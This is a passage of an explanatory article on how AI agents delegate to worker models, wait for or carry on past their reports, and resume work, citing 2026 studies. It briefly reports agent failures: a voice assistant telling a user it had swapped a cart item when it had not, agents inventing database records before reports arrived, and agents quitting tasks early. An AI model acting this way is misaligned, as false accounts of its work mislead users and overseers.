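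When a model with 1.7 billion parameters served as both delegator and worker, 27.9% of answers matched the reference exactly. Replacing the delegator with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised this to 39.2%, and replacing the worker as well raised it only to 41.8%. Cai and colleagues conclude that splitting up the question is the bottleneck.

In one of their examples, the question is who the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, was. DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked a worker for Hugh's father and then for the father's mother, which gave the right answer. The small model asked for Hugh's mother and then for her parents. The worker answered both questions correctly, but the final answer was wrong because the small model had asked the wrong questions, so a better worker would not have helped.

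The conclusion is less clear for models of intermediate size. Combining results from different parts of the paper gives the following percentages of exact matches, with each gain measured from the 27.9% that the smallest model achieved in both roles:

| Delegator | With smallest worker | With worker of its own size | Gain from delegator | Further gain from worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | 31.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
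| Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 36.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2 | 41.8 | 11.3 | 2.6 |

With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, improving the worker helped about as much as improving the delegator. The delegator clearly mattered more only with the two largest models. Cai and colleagues never paired a strong worker with the smallest delegator, so it is unknown how much a strong worker would help there.

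Their workers also had an easy job. Each had at most three turns to answer a question about a single fact, and a small worker trained for this job did as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The worker's ability probably matters more for open research on the web, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Finding out whether a mine has reopened, for example, may require comparing a press release with a regulator's notice and noticing that one is older.

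### How current models delegate

A powerful model may delegate poorly. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 166 workplace tasks, such as collecting course records and producing a spreadsheet from them. Each model attempted every task alone and with the option of calling specialised workers, which the researchers had judged in advance to be useful for 89 tasks and unnecessary for 77. In the table, "missed" is the share of the 89 tasks on which a model called no worker, and "needless" is the share of the 77 on which it called at least one. The last column gives the change in success rate compared with working alone.

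| Model | Missed | Needless | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −4.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +4.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +10.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | +3.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on almost every task, which cost an additional $4.20 per task. It failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of these failures to faulty or unchecked results from workers. In one case, a worker took only a few steps and left necessary information out of its summary. Other workers relied on the summary when they produced the final documents. The task failed after 41 steps, although the model had solved it alone in 21.

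Kimi K3 delegated on only about a third of the tasks, and was the only model to improve its success rate while spending less, saving $0.40 per task. But much of its improvement did not come from using workers. Across all eight models, Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which a model did better with workers available, and in 305 of them the model never called one. The different instructions may have led it to a better approach, or it may have been luckier on that attempt.

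The needless and missed rates also depend on the researchers' view of when a worker is useful. They favoured delegation when tasks could run in parallel or when reading would fill the running model's context, and they did not derive their plans from measured results. Even well-chosen delegation may save time without improving the answer. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their ideal plan for each task, it succeeded about as often as it did alone. Their efficiency and cost scores imply that the plans cut the number of steps by about 13%, counting only the slowest of any parallel workers, but roughly tripled the cost.

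The test may also have been unfair to some models. All eight models used a harness based on Kimi Code, from the company that makes Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning effort, while Kimi K3 and both GLM models ran at maximum. The results are fairly good evidence that models differ greatly in when they delegate, but poor evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol would do as badly in its own maker's harness. Only 16 of the 89 tasks judged to need workers were academic research.

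### A worker as context management

Lan and colleagues argue that SearchSwarm is one agent managing its own context. The running model and the worker are the same model, with the same π governing both histories. The brief is a summary the model writes before entering a fresh context, and the report is a summary it brings back. On this view, delegation resembles compaction, except that the model plans it instead of waiting until the context window is nearly full.

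Some evidence supports this view. In Cai and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B scored 31.4% when it did everything in one context and 36.9% when it filled every role in separate contexts, so dividing up the work helped even though the same model did all of it. SearchSwarm scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, almost the same as MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context in other ways and scored 67.9%. The two models were trained differently, but the result gives little reason to think that workers have a special advantage over other ways to save space.

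The description fits less well when workers differ from the running model. Lu and colleagues' coordinating agent chose a model for each task, usually an expensive one for writing proofs and a cheaper one for searching the library of existing results. Workers can also run in parallel, which a single context cannot do.

Li and colleagues treat delegation and summarising as separate operations that can complement each other. Their trained model scored 47.3% without either change, 52.2% when it could summarise its progress and continue in a second context window, and 55.6% when workers could start their own workers. Both changes allowed more computation, so the comparison doesn't establish which operation is better.

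Compaction and delegation also differ in the information available to the summarizer. A model that compacts its own history can use the unfinished argument to choose what to keep. A worker has read the sources, but its only information about the argument is the brief b, so it may leave out the footnote about leftover ore unless the brief indicates that the footnote could matter.

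## Waiting for the worker or carrying on

The lithium model has sent its brief about the Harrow mine, and the worker will need several minutes to read the owner's reports and the regulator's notices. The running model can either stop until the worker reports (blocking delegation) or work on something else in the meantime (background delegation). Blocking guarantees that the answer is in the context window before the model writes anything that depends on it. Background delegation can be faster, but the model has to keep track of the open question and judge how much it can do without the answer.

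*SpecHop* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026) cites measurements in which web search took 73% of the running time of research agents that used GPT-5, and up to 91% in complex cases. A worker may make dozens of searches, so a running model that waits for it could be idle for most of a task.

### How a report reaches the running model

A report can reach the running model in three ways: the model waits for it, the model checks for it (polling), or the harness delivers it unasked (push).

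The simplest way to wait is blocking delegation, where the call that starts the worker returns the worker's report once the worker has finished. This pauses only the running model. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compares these arrangements in a harness where workers started in the same step run in parallel, so three eight-minute searches take about eight minutes. A model that has delegated in the background can also wait later by calling a tool that pauses it until a report arrives.

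When a model polls, it periodically queries the harness to see whether the worker has finished. Each check uses a step and some tokens, and a finished report goes unread until the next check. LangChain warns developers about models that start a background worker and then check on it in a tight loop. Such a model does no other work while it waits, just as if it had blocked, and it also uses steps and tokens on the checks.

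With push, the harness puts the report into the running model's context as soon as it can. It adds text only between the model's steps, so in Samway and colleagues' harness the report appears at the end of the next tool result, whichever tool that came from. The model is very unlikely to miss it there, but the report may interrupt the model's reasoning at an awkward point, and several long reports at once can take up a lot of the context window. A harness can reduce the disruption by timing the delivery. For example, the voice assistant in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) holds finished results while the user or the assistant is talking, and combines those that arrive close together.

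### The life of a background task

LangChain added background workers to its Deep Agents software in April 2026. According to the company's *Deep Agents v0.5* (2026), waiting for workers had mattered less when they finished in seconds, but it became a bottleneck as they took on research that lasts minutes. LangChain's documentation describes the stages of a background task, which for the mine would be as follows.

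The running model calls a start tool with its brief. The server opens a separate conversation for the worker and immediately returns an identifier, the task number, which the running model needs for all later interactions with the worker. LangChain stores task numbers outside the message history because compaction could otherwise delete them, leaving a worker researching a question that the running model has no record of asking. Models also sometimes shorten the number when they copy it, which makes the lookup fail.

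A status check shows whether the worker is still running, has succeeded, has failed or is waiting for a person. If it has succeeded, the check also returns the report. The model has to make a new check each time, because an old "running" status stays in its context after the worker has finished. LangChain's standard instructions warn models against relying on old statuses, but this evidently still happens, because the documentation lists it as a known problem.

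Suppose the running model learns during the search that Harrow's owner changed its name last year. It can send this to the worker as a follow-up instruction under the same task number. By default, the server interrupts the worker and restarts it with its earlier conversation plus the new message. A developer can queue the message instead, so the worker finishes its current run first. If the running model drops the argument about the mine, it can cancel the task.

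When the worker finishes, fails or needs input, the server notifies the running model. If the worker and the model run in the same deployment, the notification wakes an idle model, while a busy one receives it at the start of its next run. The documentation still listed these notifications as a test feature. If the worker has paused for permission, the request goes to the user.

Docker's *Background Agents Tool* offers similar functions and also lets the model wait for a whole group of workers. The wait ends after five minutes unless the model sets another limit of up to an hour. The tool then returns whatever is ready and leaves the unfinished workers running. Docker cautions that "all done" means only that every worker has stopped, so the model has to check each one for failure. For example, if a website blocked the worker that was looking for signs of a restart, its lack of findings is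 not evidence that the mine is still closed.

### How much time background work saves

Suppose 10 minutes of the remaining lithium work have nothing to do with the mine, such as a section on battery demand. Another 5 minutes need the answer, because the model has to recalculate the shortfall. The search takes 8 minutes. If the model blocks, the times add up:

8 + 10 + 5 = 23 minutes

If the worker searches in the background, the report arrives while the model is still writing about batteries, and only the longer of the two activities counts:

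max(8, 10) + 5 = 15 minutes

Carrying on instead of waiting saves the shorter of the search time and the independent work time, here 8 minutes. If all 15 minutes of remaining work depend on the answer, the model has nothing to do during the search, so the task takes 8 + 15 = 23 minutes either way.

The worker also has to start early. A model that writes the battery section first and then asks about the mine needs 10 + 8 + 5 = 23 minutes, the same as if it had asked first and waited for the worker. If it asks after 4 minutes, it can do the remaining 6 minutes of independent work while the worker runs, and it finishes in 4 + 8 + 5 = 17 minutes.

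*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a coding agent's instructions, which apply this reasoning. The agent should itself do any work its next step depends on, delegate work that can run in parallel, and not wait "by reflex". This is good advice for saving time, but it's incomplete for research, because a worker that saves no time can still keep two hundred pages out of the running model's context window.

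The calculation is also valid only if the model can tell which work is independent. If the battery section uses a lithium price that depends on supply, the news about Harrow changes that section too, even though it may look unaffected.

### Blocking and background teams compared

Samway and colleagues, most of them at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, measured what happens when a running model carries on. They used programming tasks, so the results apply to research only by analogy. In each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, an agent receives a program's documentation and a finished copy of the program that it can run but not look inside. The agent has to write new code that behaves the same way, and hidden tests determine its score.

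A lead model, in the role of the running model, could start up to five workers. The main experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol as both lead and worker and ran every task three times. With minimal instructions, the lead was told how its tools worked and that assignments shouldn't conflict. With detailed instructions, it was told to plan, write and then check the program, using workers at every stage. In another version, workers only investigated the program and reported back, while the lead wrote and checked all the code. The single agents were given either minimal instructions or the same three-stage plan.

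| Arrangement | Score out of 100 | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, minimal | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Blocking team, minimal | 61.8 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Background team, minimal | 55.9 | $0.91 | 2.6 |
| Single agent, detailed | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Blocking team, detailed | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 |
| Background team, detailed | 63.2 | $2.55 | 7.6 |
| Blocking team, workers investigate only | 63.4 | $1.12 | 4.7 |
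| Background team, workers investigate only | 63.6 | $1.24 | 5.1 |

Every team beat the single agent with comparable instructions, at roughly three to seven times the cost. Background delegation was faster than blocking delegation in two of the three comparisons, but every team was slower than the single agent.

Under minimal instructions, background delegation cut the time by 60% but lost about 6 points. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished. The detailed instructions, which told the lead to collect every report before moving on, closed the gap but shrank the time saving to 20%, so much of the original time saving probably came from leaving work unfinished.

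Collecting every report may not explain all of the improvement, because the detailed instructions also changed how the lead divided up the work. The loss also hardly appeared with OpenAI's cheaper models. Under minimal instructions, blocking and background teams scored 48.6 and 48.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.1 and 39.0 with GPT-5.6 Luna. A developer can't assume that every model will finish too early, but the instruction to collect every report is easy to add.

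The teams whose workers only investigated are the closest to a running model with research workers. They matched the teams that used workers throughout, at about half the cost. Running the workers in the background saved no time. This fits the timing example, since the lead could do little of the writing until it had the findings on how the program behaved.

Investigators could also run on a cheaper model, Luna, which costs 5–6% as much per token as Sol. When Luna workers investigated for a Sol lead that waited for them, the team scored 60.1 at $0.40 per task, 2.4 points more than a single Sol agent for an extra two cents. When the lead carried on working instead, Luna workers produced 47.5% of the gain from Sol workers for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna workers wrote code, however, the team scored lower than Sol alone. A strong lead can apparently use a weak model's observations more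 easily than its code. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that a powerful delegator gets good results from small searchers.

Adding investigators kept improving results, at least up to sixteen. In a single run, a Sol lead with sixteen Luna investigators scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Each investigator ran the program about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams returned more information. Adding workers who wrote or checked code stopped helping beyond four.

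The advantage of investigation depends on how much there is to find out. On Commit0-Lite, a benchmark that supplies the file layout and the tests, workers generally helped most by writing code, although it has only 16 tasks and Sol already scored perfectly on 12 of them. Investigation is also more reliable on ProgramBench than on the web, because a worker can run the program repeatedly and see directly what it does, whereas a web source such as a press release about a mine may be wrong.

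In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss on more varied tasks, including office work and negotiation. They ran nine models on 200 tasks and delivered the workers' results either one at a time while the main agent worked, or all together once every worker had finished. All nine models succeeded less often with one-at-a-time delivery, and their average success rate fell from 29.7% to 26.0%. Eight also used more tokens. In one scheduling task, the main agent gave its final answer while a worker still held half of the required plans, and the harness shut the worker down before it could deliver them.

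### Working on a guess

A running model with nothing independent left to do can also guess the answer and carry on. The lithium model might assume that Harrow is still closed and start the 15 minutes of work that depends on that. If the worker confirms the guess after 8 minutes, the model has lost no time and finishes in 15. If the worker refutes it, the model has to throw away 8 minutes of work, find and remove anything else the guess affected, and start again.

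Let p be the chance that the guess is right and r the minutes needed to clean up after a wrong one. The average time is

15p + (23 + r)(1 − p)

With p = 0.6 and r = 3, this comes to 19.4 minutes, compared with 23 for waiting. Guessing saves time on average whenever p is above r/(8 + r), or 0.27 here, so it can save time even when the guess is probably wrong. This comparison overstates the benefit of guessing. The running model started a worker because its memory was doubtful on this point, so p is likely to be low. The formula also leaves out the discarded work and assumes that the model finds every passage that relied on the guess.

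Saberi and colleagues' system, SpecHop, avoids the last problem for agents that search. When the agent requests a search, a small model or a store of earlier results quickly predicts what the search will return. The agent continues from the prediction while the real search runs. Once the real result arrives, a checking step compares the two. If they are equivalent, the agent keeps its work. Otherwise the harness deletes everything that followed from the prediction and resumes from the last confirmed point. The largest possible saving, as a share of the total time, is

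p(1 − α) / (1 + β)

where α is the time to make a prediction and β the time the model spends writing between searches, both as fractions of the search time. If 60% of predictions are right, α is 0.1 and β is 0.25, the saving is at most 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.25, or 43%. In tests on questions that need several searches, Saberi and colleagues saved up to 40%.

A clean reversal like this is possible because searching changes nothing outside the agent's context. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that edit files and run programs. Its harness tries out predicted actions in an isolated copy of the working environment and skips any whose effects it can't contain. Accuracy fell quickly when one guess rested on another. Predictions of an agent's exact next action were right 20.9% of the time, but a chain of three was right only 2.4% of the time and a chain of five 1.2%. A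 yes-or-no guess about a mine is much easier, but three independent guesses that are each 60% likely to be right still have only a 22% chance of all being right. The lithium model should keep its provisional text in a separate file, build no further guesses on it, and send nothing to the client until the worker has reported.

An ordinary running model cannot undo its work automatically, so it has to make repairs itself. Zeng and colleagues' benchmark includes 25 tasks in which an authoritative result arrives after the agent has proceeded on provisional information. In one, the correct details of an invoice arrive after the agent has already checked the folder and the summary table. Half of the score depends on whether the agent changes what the new information affects, leaves valid work alone, avoids forbidden actions and repeats the necessary checks. The other half depends on the final state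 of the work. The nine models averaged 29.1 out of 100, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 38.7.

These scores somewhat understate the models' ability to make repairs, because a run that ended before the result arrived scored zero. But the models did make unwarranted guesses. When asked to recover a database from an encrypted log, two agents invented records from assumptions before any worker had reported. Both had solved the task when they received all the reports together.

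One remedy is to rebuild the plan every time a report arrives. When Zeng and colleagues told three models to do this, overall scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and model calls rose by 7.5–10.2%. They didn't check whether the models obeyed. Starting over entirely is also wasteful. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) studies a related case, in which a user changes a request partway through. On one benchmark, 43% of the work in a restart went on redoing results that were still valid. The paper proposes keeping, patching or discarding each earlier result separately. For the mine, the model might keep most of the battery section, patch the shortfall figure and discard a paragraph about rising prices. However, a frontier model was unreliable when it judged the results one by one, so this choice is hard to leave to the model.

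### Collecting reports as they arrive

The running model can also avoid guessing by leaving dependent work unplanned until the answer arrives. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a research system around this idea. HTN stands for hierarchical task network, a tree that divides tasks into smaller ones and records which tasks need the results of others. A planning model splits up a task only after the results that task needs have come back.

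In one of their examples, the question leads from a 1993 role-playing-game supplement to a children's book by one of its authors, and then to a radio station. The planner first had workers identify the supplement, which had four authors. It waited for that answer before writing the next task, which was to check which of the four had written a children's book in 2015. A version that planned everything in advance had to search separately for children's authors who had worked on role-playing games, then compare the two lists. Both versions found the answer, but the one that waited used 15 workers and the other used 20.

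For each task that is ready to carry out, a model called an orchestrator manages up to three workers at a time. It repeats a short cycle:

1. It collects any reports that have arrived and updates its list of workers still running.
2. It compares the reports with the question and decides whether to start more workers, wait or finish.
3. If it starts workers, it writes their assignments to fill a gap or check a disputed claim, without repeating work already under way.
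4. If it finishes, it stops any workers it no longer needs and combines the reports into one result.

An early report can therefore lead to a new search while slower workers are still reading. The orchestrator may finish early, as the Sol leads did, but its instructions allow this only when a separate worker has confirmed the answer or no promising line of research remains. The planner is less flexible, because it starts a batch of tasks and waits for all of them to end or stop before it plans the next batch. Delegation therefore runs in the background within each task but is close to blocking between batches.

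Deng and colleagues compared systems that all used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. HTN-Orchestrate answered 89.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly. Agent Team, in which one main agent divides up the work and combines the reports, scored 87.3%, and a single ReAct agent scored 73.9%. In a smaller sample, HTN-Orchestrate was faster than Agent Team on 112 of the 165 questions that both answered correctly, and typically took about 30% less time.

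Postponing plans improved speed more clearly than accuracy. When the system had to plan everything in advance, its median time rose from 25 to 30 minutes, and it answered 181 of 200 questions correctly instead of 184, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing each orchestrator and its team with one researcher cut the median time to 18 minutes and gave 179 correct answers, with about a quarter as many workers.

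## Taking up the line of thought again

Suppose the worker reports that the Harrow mine is still shut, but that the owner's plant is processing ore mined before the closure. The running model has already built half of its argument without this information. Resumption means revising the parts of that argument that the finding affects, keeping the rest and going on to the next step.

A model can fail to do this and still seem to make progress. It might discard the argument and rebuild it with the finding included, which should give a consistent result but repeats work that was already sound. It might acknowledge the report and then finish the paragraph it had already planned, leaving the finding unused in its context window. Or it might throw out conclusions that never depended on the mine. One way to detect an unused finding is to ask whether the model would have written the same next page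 if the worker had returned the opposite answer.

### How a finding enters the reasoning

Most findings arrive as a tool result at a pause between steps, so the running model has both its unfinished argument and the report in its context window when it continues. But the report doesn't change anything the model has already written. Cao (2026) explains in *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* that an ordinary language model treats each token as fixed once produced, so late information naturally affects only later text. If the lithium draft gives Harrow's output as zero, that figure stays until the model opens the file and changes it.

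A harness can also insert the finding into unfinished reasoning. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this can take minutes. A harness that controls how the model generates text can stop the model partway through, add the finding and let it continue. The model gets the finding sooner this way, but the method generally requires an open model, because the makers of closed models don't let outside software edit reasoning in progress.

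Another option is to divide the thinking into short calls. *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that starts a new call every half second while the user is speaking, with at most two running at once. Each call reads the latest transcript and a shared record of completed reasoning and tool results. A result that arrives during one call goes into the next, so it doesn't interrupt the call in progress. When the user stops speaking, a separate model checks the record against the full request and answers.

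On a test with 100 recordings, Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that threw away any output that wasn't finished within its time window. The share of necessary tool calls that the assistant completed early and then reused rose from 35% to 51%, and the average delay before the final answer fell from 6.9 to 4.4 seconds. However, in 4% of the recordings the assistant based its answer on wrong or outdated results, even though it had also made a correct request. In one recording, it put a $99.99 coffee maker in the shopping cart before it heard the user's $50 limit. It then found a $40 model and told the user it had added that one, but it hadn't removed the first and gave the cart total as $99.99.

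AsyncReasoning, a method from *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025), removes the pause. The same model writes its private thoughts and its public answer at the same time, and it can read each stream while writing the other. This works even though the model takes a single sequence of text, because the order of that sequence depends only on how the model encodes positions.

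To choose its next token, a model compares a vector for the current position, the query q, with a stored vector for each earlier token, the key k. In the common rotary encoding, the model first rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position. If the query is at position i and the key at position j, the comparison gives

R(i)q · R(j)k = q · R(j − i)k

where R(n) is the rotation for position n. Only the distance between the two tokens matters. Software can therefore make a block of stored text appear nearer or farther away by rotating the query by a different amount, without moving or recomputing the text.

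Suppose the model has written 100 tokens of thought and 40 tokens of answer. The answer stream needs the prompt first, then the thoughts, then the answer, so its latest token should be 139 positions after the first thought token. The thinking stream needs the answer before the thoughts, so its latest token should be 99 positions after the first thought token. AsyncReasoning stores each token once and uses a different rotation for each stream to account for these positions. At the end of each paragraph, or after 20 tokens of thought, it also prompts the model to judge whether its thoughts are far enough ahead to continue the answer. If "no" is more probable than "yes", AsyncReasoning pauses the answer.

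AsyncReasoning needs no training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B answered 53% correctly when it thought first, 49% with AsyncReasoning and 20% without thinking. A listener would have spent about 32 minutes in silence when the model thought first, and 8 with AsyncReasoning.

Yakushev and colleagues also split mathematics problems in two and inserted the second part, which added or corrected something, while the model was working. When the second part came early, accuracy was close to that of a model given the whole problem at the start. Accuracy fell when it came later, perhaps partly because the model had already finished some answers. A harness could insert a worker's report in the same way. Running the worker as a parallel stream would be less attractive, because it would put all two hundred pages of the worker's reading in the running model's context.

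Cao proposes a more radical change, based on diffusion language models. These start from a mostly blank text and refine many positions over repeated passes, so some of these models can revise earlier text. In Cao's design, evidence would open the passages it conflicts with to revision, make the passages it supports more stable, and leave unrelated passages as they are. This is almost exactly what good resumption requires, but Cao reports no experiments.

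### Interrupting a model in mid-thought

The most direct test of insertion comes from Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. Normally a model M takes a question q and produces a chain of reasoning r and an answer a. The researchers recorded the full chain, cut it after a fraction X of its length, inserted an update u and let the model continue:

M(q) → r_X

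M(q, r_X, u) → (r′, a′)

Here r_X is the reasoning up to the cut, r′ is the reasoning after it and a′ is the final answer. The cuts came at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The main measure was the probability that a′ was correct for the updated question.

The researchers altered existing mathematics and programming problems, then wrote updates that restored the originals. For example, a model might start on a triangle with two sides of 10 units and learn partway through that they should be 8. The updates were necessary for a correct solution, except for some programming updates that only supplied test cases. The models could have remembered the original answers, but they almost never gave those answers when they received the altered problem without the update.

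The main results cover three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. At the 30% cut, Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after an update to what they call self-doubt, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and continues with its original reasoning. In one programming problem, a jury awards scores from 0 upward, and the update changes the minimum to 1. The model repeatedly compared the two statements instead of adopting the correction, although it had been instructed to expect updates.

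GPT-5 labelled the instances of self-doubt and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 50. The 80% figure doesn't describe every model, since GPT-OSS-20B showed very little of this behaviour.

Adding a short note to the inserted text removed the loss on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. The note was written as if the model were saying that the update came from the user, that it had verified this and that it now needed to revise its reasoning. A paraphrase worked about as well. Waiting for the end of a paragraph before interrupting made no real difference, so the loss doesn't seem to come from cutting a sentence in half.

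Continuing also usually took less reasoning than restarting. On programming problems with the added text, GPT-OSS-20B never used more than 110% of its normal amount of reasoning. Stopping at the 90% point and starting again would use about 190%.

This remedy is less suitable for a worker's report. In the experiment, the update was always right and came from the person who had set the problem, so doubting it was a mistake. A worker's finding is evidence that may be wrong. Telling the model that someone has verified the finding would probably make it accept false findings too. It would be safer to tell the model which question the report answers, what sources it cites and which assumption it contradicts, then ask the model to decide whether to accept the finding before continuing.

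These were mostly small models, and none was near the frontier at the end of 2026. GPT-OSS-120B had the same problems, as did a version of GPT-5.4-Mini that wrote its reasoning inside its answer, though interrupting that text is a poor substitute for interrupting the model's real reasoning. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its accuracy even on easy problems, where the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions held up. The newer models in Zeng and colleagues' repair tasks also handled late results badly, so better models evidently still have this difficulty.

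### Interrupting an agent at work

An agent that has already acted has more to put right than its reasoning. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents during 165 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. By default the interruption came 60% of the way through the agent's original sequence of actions. It took one of three forms:

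- An addition supplied a missing requirement.
- A revision corrected a mistake in the request.
- A retraction removed a requirement that the user no longer wanted.

The researchers compared agents that received the message with agents that never did, and judged both against the user's final request. The table gives the success rates of the strongest and weakest of the six models.

| Interruption | Claude Opus 4.5, no message | Claude Opus 4.5, message | Mistral Large 3, no message | Mistral Large 3, message |
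|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

Both models clearly used the messages, especially the revisions, without which success was almost impossible. The harm from the interruption itself is harder to judge because Zou and colleagues did not report results for agents that had the complete request from the start. Some of the failures must have been on tasks that the agents could not have done even without an interruption.

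Late messages did not cause a collapse like the one seen mid-thought. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came after 20% of the original actions and on 57% when it came after 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. A web agent may handle late changes more easily because it can return to a form and edit one field, and because it has already learned its way around the site. The researchers also conclude that late messages hurt weaker models more, but this is doubtful because their table has identical rows for different models.

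Their case study gives an example of an unused finding. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The unsuccessful agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. The successful agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. The lithium model has the same kind of problem if its shortfall comes from a spreadsheet. Writing "Harrow's plant is processing leftover ore" in the report doesn't change the cell that contains Harrow's output.

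### Conversation, checkpoint or notes

If the report arrives after eight minutes, the lithium model can continue in the same conversation. If it arrives after the session has ended, or the model has failed partway through, the harness can resume by reloading the full conversation, restoring a checkpoint (a copy of the work saved earlier) or starting a fresh session from notes.

The full conversation preserves the most, including the reasons for each decision, but also mistakes and habits. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines a run of CORAL, a research system whose agents keep long-running sessions, that tried to speed up a program for graphics chips. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and they made no tool calls in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions. Restarts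 didn't help, because CORAL reloaded the conversation in which each agent had decided to stop, and the agent largely repeated that decision.

Restoring a checkpoint can return an agent to a point before the trouble started, but the newest checkpoint is not always the right one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which checkpoint A holds an approved document and the later checkpoint B holds an experimental edit that failed a check. A tool call then fails. Starting over would discard the approved work, and restoring B would bring back the rejected edit. The agent should normally return to A, provided the approval still applies.

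Zhang and Liu argue that the harness must approve a starting point and a next action together. Version A of the document may be sound, but if the failed call might already have sent an email, repeating the call could send it twice. Sometimes no combination is acceptable and the harness should stop. They also point out that a good final result can hide a bad choice, since an agent might restore version B and happen to repair it later. Their tests, which used small file tasks with rules supplied in advance, demonstrate the distinction but don't measure how often real agents resume from the wrong place.

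For the lithium model, a new finding can make an old checkpoint unsuitable even though nothing has failed. Yesterday's draft may have passed every check, but its figure for Harrow is now wrong. The model can still restore the draft to correct that figure, but not to send it to the client as is.

In the system built by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, no agent carries its conversation from one session to the next. The harness stores the candidate programs and their measured results, and builds a new context for every session. An advisor gets a summary of all lines of research and assigns experiments. Each worker gets only its assignment, its current program and the outcome of its last attempt. The summary separates ideas that ran but brought no improvement from ideas that failed because of a bug, so that the advisor doesn't abandon a promising direction after a crash.

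On a task that measures a program's speed in processor cycles, where fewer is better, the system averaged 1,112 over three runs with GPT-5.5. The strongest of three rival systems averaged 1,276, and every run of the new system beat all nine runs of its rivals. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study which found that several short coding-agent sessions could outperform one long session on the same budget.

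These results support the whole system more than they support fresh sessions alone. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested the same system with its conversations kept. EvoX, a rival system, also started a fresh agent for each attempt in this comparison, but it averaged 1,343 cycles, about the same as CORAL's 1,350. What the harness puts into a fresh session seems to matter at least as much as the fresh start. When the researchers let every worker read the full record and the other workers' programs, a single long run ended at 1,336 cycles.

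The main objection to resuming from notes is that they leave out the reasons behind what they record. A note might record a shortfall of 40,000 tonnes but omit that this assumes no output from Harrow. It might list a trade newsletter as unreliable without explaining that the newsletter named no source. A fresh session that reads these notes cannot tell which figures the worker's report affects, and it may reconsider the newsletter when another site repeats the story. Missing reasons do less harm in Zhang and colleagues' tasks, because a program measures every new attempt and exposes bad ones, whereas a supply forecast cannot be scored the same day.

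Notes can keep reasons if the harness requires the agent to record them. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-use agent that resumes from a compact record of its current requirements, useful values such as file paths, and the evidence for its progress. Each requirement is marked pending, verified or invalidated, and only a separate checking step can change its status. The harness raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a benchmark of desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%. But another harness, Agent S3, reached 60.2% with the same model, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of resuming from the record.

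For research, the full conversation is probably the best starting point while it is short and recent, because it still contains the reasons for earlier conclusions. After several days, or once an agent starts repeating itself, a new session started from notes seems better, as long as each note records the reasons for its conclusion. The harness should also keep the old conversation on disk so the model can look up a missing reason without reloading everything.

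### Which conclusions to reopen

The report that Harrow is shut matches the draft's description of the mine, but the leftover ore contradicts the draft's assumption that a closed mine supplies nothing. A model could easily miss this if it notes only that it was right about the closure. Suppose the ore will yield 6,000 tonnes next year. The table compares what the model should do in this case with what it should do if the mine had returned to its former output of 50,000 tonnes.

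| Earlier conclusion | Mine shut, plant using leftover ore | Mine producing 50,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow is closed | Keep, and cite the new source | Withdraw |
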